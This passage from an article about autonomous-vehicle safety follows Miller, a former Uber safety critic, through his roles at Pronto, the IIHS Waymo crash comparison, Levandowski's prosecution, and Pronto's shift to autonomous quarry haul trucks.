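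The best independent evidence on the crash record of self-driving cars comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. They used the description of each crash to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on just two crashes.

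This is a much firmer result than anything available in 2019, but it doesn't show that Miller's figures were wrong. He measured unfinished software from many companies, with safety drivers supervising it, and counted every crash, however minor. Teoh and colleagues measured one company's cars after it had removed the driver, and discarded 78% of the industry's reported crashes as too minor. Their finding still undercuts any claim that self-driving cars in general are more dangerous than human drivers.

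How researchers treat minor crashes can still change the crash rates they find. Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, put Waymo's rate in California at about 10 crashes per million miles, Land Line reports. That was lower than the rate of nearly 14 for ride-hailing drivers but far higher than the 2.24 for human drivers in general. Her rate is about eight times the IIHS one, most likely because she included many small collisions that the IIHS researchers left out.

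Nobody can make the IIHS comparison for other companies, because since 2021 NHTSA has required them to report crashes but not the mileage needed to calculate a rate. The researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's vehicles and 10 involving those of Zoox, another robotaxi company, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but they couldn't tell whether those numbers were high or low. Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so the researchers also couldn't calculate a rate for another 25 of its police-reportable crashes, which happened under human supervision, the kind of driving Miller studied.

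Miller could make his comparison because California requires companies to report their test miles. IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company nationwide to report mileage, and Waymo supports better reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). An industry association has also proposed a national data repository, but as of July 2026 the legislation had stalled in Congress.

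## Safety officer and chief executive at Pronto

Gizmodo reports that Miller left Uber in March 2018 for another job but doesn't name the employer. By April 2019, when he published his crash-rate study, he was chief safety officer at Pronto. He could have gone straight there, because Axios' *CEO indictment hangs over Pronto.ai* (2019) described the company in August 2019 as a year and a half old, which would date its founding to about February 2018. But the accounts of his later promotion don't say when he joined, and he may have worked somewhere else first.

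### Pronto and Copilot

Anthony Levandowski and Ognen Stojanovski founded Pronto in San Francisco with other engineers. Levandowski had led Uber's self-driving unit after Uber bought Otto, and Stojanovski told an industry meeting in 2019 that Pronto's staff included "key members of the Otto team", so Miller probably knew some of his colleagues already. Pronto had fewer than 100 employees, and Levandowski was thought to be funding most of the company himself, according to Axios.

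Levandowski introduced Pronto in late 2018 with a video of a Toyota Prius driving itself across the country. He told Roberts (2019), in *Q&A*, that he never touched the brakes, accelerator or steering between San Francisco and New York. He also conceded that the company would have to repeat the drive "many thousands of times" to get the technology to where it wanted.

Pronto's first product, Copilot, was a more modest Level 2 system, sold as a $5,000 kit for Class 8 trucks on highways. Its adaptive cruise control held a set speed but slowed the truck to keep a gap behind the vehicle ahead. Its lane centering kept the truck in the middle of its lane, and its emergency braking could bring the truck to a full stop before a collision.

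Copilot used one forward-looking camera, according to CCJ's *New Pronto CEO*, though Pronto could fit three to collect data for later versions. It could also use radar from another company's safety system as a backup, if the truck had one. It did not use lidar, which Pronto called a "crutch". Stojanovski said that rivals relied on brittle prototype equipment costing more than $150,000, while Pronto used low-cost cameras from established car-parts suppliers. FleetOwner reported that Copilot worked on any highway and did not need a high-definition map.

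Leaving out lidar had a legal advantage too, because the files that Google accused Levandowski of taking included lidar designs. The published accounts don't show whether this influenced Pronto's choice.

Luxury cars already had features similar to Copilot's, and Freightliner had unveiled a Level 2 system for its Cascadia truck earlier in 2019. Stojanovski responded that trucks lagged well behind cars in safety technology, so even familiar features could do a lot of good. That is plausible, but he offered no crash data for Copilot.

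### Why Pronto kept the driver

Miller had accused other companies of selling "science fiction", and Pronto's founders agreed that driverless vehicles were a long way off. Levandowski told Roberts he had once assumed trucks would go straight to Level 4, but the technology's progress over ten years had changed his mind. Stojanovski said the industry was still "awaiting a scientific breakthrough".

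Driver assistance was also consistent with Miller's complaint about excess testing on public roads. Robotaxi companies send out cars just to test them, but a fleet could use Copilot on trips its trucks were already making. Stojanovski also argued that if better assistance made human drivers safer, driverless vehicles would have to meet a higher standard.

The weakness of this approach is that people stop paying attention. Uber's safety driver in Tempe had stopped watching a system that rarely failed, and a trucker using a Level 2 system could do the same. When Roberts asked about this, Levandowski said that Pronto hadn't seen it happen and that professional drivers understood they were still responsible for the vehicle. Yet in the same interview he said drivers liked the product because they could "lean back and relax".

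Miller seemed more concerned about the problem. He told CCJ that Pronto was focused on "actively insuring that a driver is alert and attentive". Copilot didn't record video of incidents or score drivers on risk, but he encouraged customers to use other companies' systems for that. Pronto also wanted Copilot to prevent a crash even when a driver made a serious mistake, whereas Uber had switched off its Volvos' own emergency braking in self-driving mode. The accounts of Copilot don't cover how it checked that drivers were paying attention or how well its braking performed in tests.

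### His promotion to chief executive

On 27 August 2019, federal prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. They alleged that he had taken more than 14,000 files from Google's self-driving program before leaving in 2016 to start Otto. His lawyers denied any wrongdoing and said he was still working at Google when he downloaded any files. Levandowski stepped down as Pronto's chief executive, and the company promptly promoted Miller to replace him.

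When Miller took over Pronto, Axios reported that it was unclear whether the company could survive without Levandowski and that competitors were already trying to hire its staff. Pronto said it would still start shipping Copilot to customers that year. "We have deadlines and we are going to meet them," Miller said in the Los Angeles Times' *Pronto vows to deliver despite charges against founder* (2019). Later coverage of Pronto doesn't show whether it met that schedule.

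Miller told CCJ that he would remain chief safety officer. Holding two posts isn't surprising in such a small company, but these two can conflict. As chief executive, Miller was responsible for meeting deadlines he called "aggressive", while as safety officer he might need to delay a product. Uber's self-driving unit similarly gave its head of operations the duties of a safety manager. Miller at least came to the job from a safety post, but the accounts of his appointment don't mention anyone at Pronto who could overrule him on safety.

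Miller's view of what a leader should do closely followed his criticism of Uber. In the announcement of his appointment, which Truckinginfo quotes, he said that the industry needed leaders "willing to listen to the safety concerns of their engineers and operators", and that when they found problems they had to "stop what they are doing and fix them". A week or so earlier, he had told a podcast that "basic ethics" required a company to stop if it was putting people at risk, Streetsblog USA reported. There is no public record of whether he ever had to stop work at Pronto for this reason.

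### Working for Levandowski

Miller had criticised Uber's testing, yet he went to work for Levandowski, who had once led the unit responsible for it. Levandowski had left Uber in 2017, so the executives Miller wrote to in March 2018 were his successors. The worst failings the NTSB described, including the removal of the second person from each car, also came late in 2017 or afterwards. But Levandowski had led the unit during some of its fastest growth, and some of its bad practices may have started under him.

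"Anthony is a friend," Miller told CCJ. "I care about him a lot." He said Levandowski's priorities were elsewhere for the moment and declined to say whether he might return. He also refused to discuss Pronto's investors, which left unclear how much of the company Levandowski still owned. Pronto said the charges "relate exclusively to Lidar" and had nothing to do with its technology.

Pronto's reply dealt with the trade secrets, but not with whether someone so critical of Uber's safety culture should have trusted Levandowski, its former leader. Miller came closest to addressing that in his appointment announcement, where he said that "until Pronto" he had never seen a program come close to delivering a product that made roads safer. Levandowski's move from driverless trucks to driver assistance gives this claim some support, because it brought his approach closer to what Miller wanted.

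Pronto also used Miller's reputation to promote itself. According to Truckinginfo, its announcement presented him as a longtime advocate of safer self-driving programs, and the magazine's account recalled the email that The Information had published. A company can reasonably mention why its new chief executive is well known, but the announcement also quoted Miller as saying that Pronto "is delivering real safety benefits", and that same week he told CCJ "we are still developing the technology". He was asking the public to take Pronto's word on safety, which he had complained about other companies doing.

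### His reply to Andrew Yang

Miller's longest public statement as chief executive was about jobs. Andrew Yang, who was running for the Democratic presidential nomination, wanted to compensate workers who lost their jobs to automation, especially truck drivers, and to tax self-driving trucking companies. Many of these companies avoided commenting, but Miller responded with a long email, which FreightWaves reported in *Another autonomous trucking startup pushes back against Andrew Yang*.

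He called the belief that labour-saving equipment leads to long-term unemployment "a fallacy that can lead to great harm". He asked whether it would be wise to create jobs by carrying goods "on our backs instead of by truck". He also argued that America had more retail jobs than before online shopping, and that cash machines had led to more bank tellers because people made so many more transactions. FreightWaves noted that economists dispute both examples.

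Miller then considered what a trucking company would do with the money it saved by not hiring drivers. It could buy more trucks, invest in another industry, spend the money elsewhere, or pay it to shareholders, who would spend it. He thought employment would rise in every case. Cheaper transport would also lower prices, so people would buy more goods and companies would have more to move.

He argued that this would work even if nobody shipped anything extra. If automation cut the price of moving a truckload from Los Angeles to Dallas from $1,700 to $1,000, the buyer would have $700 left over, and spending it would create jobs elsewhere. But much of that $700 would previously have gone to the driver, who would have spent it too. The example shows how spending could move between industries, but not that total employment would rise. Cheaper transport can make a country richer in the long run,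 but that is a different argument.

Yang also worried about what would happen to the drivers themselves. Miller said the new jobs would probably be in sectors where drivers already had the right skills, but the article gives no evidence for this. Even if he was right about total employment, a driver could still spend months out of work or end up in a lower-paid job.

Miller's argument defended full automation, which Pronto wasn't yet selling. He could have answered instead that Pronto's product threatened nobody's job, since Copilot kept the driver in the cab and, by his own account, driverless vehicles were years away. Levandowski had told Roberts something similar that May, predicting that the technology would create more jobs than it took because demand for trucking would keep growing.

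### From highways to quarries

Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in March 2020, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, as FreightWaves' *From a road to perdition to an autonomous path of redemption* recounts. That article dates Pronto's focus on industrial sites and quarries to 2018, but the company was still developing Copilot for highways in 2019. Pronto had probably changed its focus by 2022, when Levandowski told *Bloomberg Businessweek* that he doubted robotaxis would become widespread.

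Pronto now sells a self-driving system for haul trucks, the large dump trucks that carry rock around a quarry or mine. It can fit the system to existing trucks from different manufacturers. The system is much closer to Level 4 than Copilot was, but its task is easier than driving on a city street, because a quarry has no ordinary traffic and its operator can control who goes in.

In February 2025 Pronto announced an agreement to put its self-driving system on more than 100 trucks belonging to Heidelberg Materials, a building-materials company, over three years. The deal made Pronto Heidelberg's only supplier of this technology in North America, according to S&P Global's *Pronto announces global agreement to deploy more than 100 autonomous haul trucks*. The deployment is small compared with that of Komatsu, which reported more than 750 autonomous trucks in 2024.

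Pronto (2026) announced that its trucks had moved more than two million tons of limestone in eight months at Heidelberg's quarry in Lake Bridgeport, Texas, and that it would expand to sites in Mitchell, Indiana, and Servtex, Texas. It described the hauling as safe but gave no incident rate. By the standard Miller set in 2019, tons hauled are no better evidence of safety than miles driven.

The company has also changed its position on lidar. In 2025 it bought SafeAI, whose system combines cameras, radar and lidar, according to Goodmans' *Pronto AI Expands Its Autonomous Haulage Power with SafeAI Acquisition*. Pronto still sells a version that uses only cameras.

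In July 2026 Pronto signed a memorandum of understanding with Hitachi Construction Machinery to work together on automating mines. The agreement isn't exclusive, and Hitachi will keep selling its own self-driving system. Pronto's chief financial officer said a project to put Pronto's technology on Hitachi's machines was still in preparation, according to International Mining's *Hitachi Construction Machinery & Pronto partner on global autonomous mining* (2026).

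By then Pronto had a new owner with its own ties to Uber. Travis Kalanick, who co-founded Uber and left in 2017, launched a robotics company called Atoms in March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick launches robotics venture Atoms* (2026) cites a report that Uber would give Atoms "major backing". Kalanick was already Pronto's largest investor, and InvestMETS's *Pronto ‘officially’ acquired by Kalanick’s Atoms* reported that Pronto confirmed in April that Atoms had bought it. Pronto is now the core of a division called Atoms Mining.

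### Where Miller is now

Miller is no longer Pronto's chief executive. International Mining identified Levandowski as chief executive in July 2026, and Pronto had already named him head of mining and transport at Atoms that spring. The last clear evidence of Miller in the job is his reply to Yang, which FreightWaves published within months of his appointment, so he could have left the post at any time in the next six and a half years.

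None of the coverage of the Heidelberg, Hitachi or Atoms deals mentions Miller, so it is unclear whether he was involved in Pronto's move to quarries, whether he still works at the company, or what he was doing as of December 2026.
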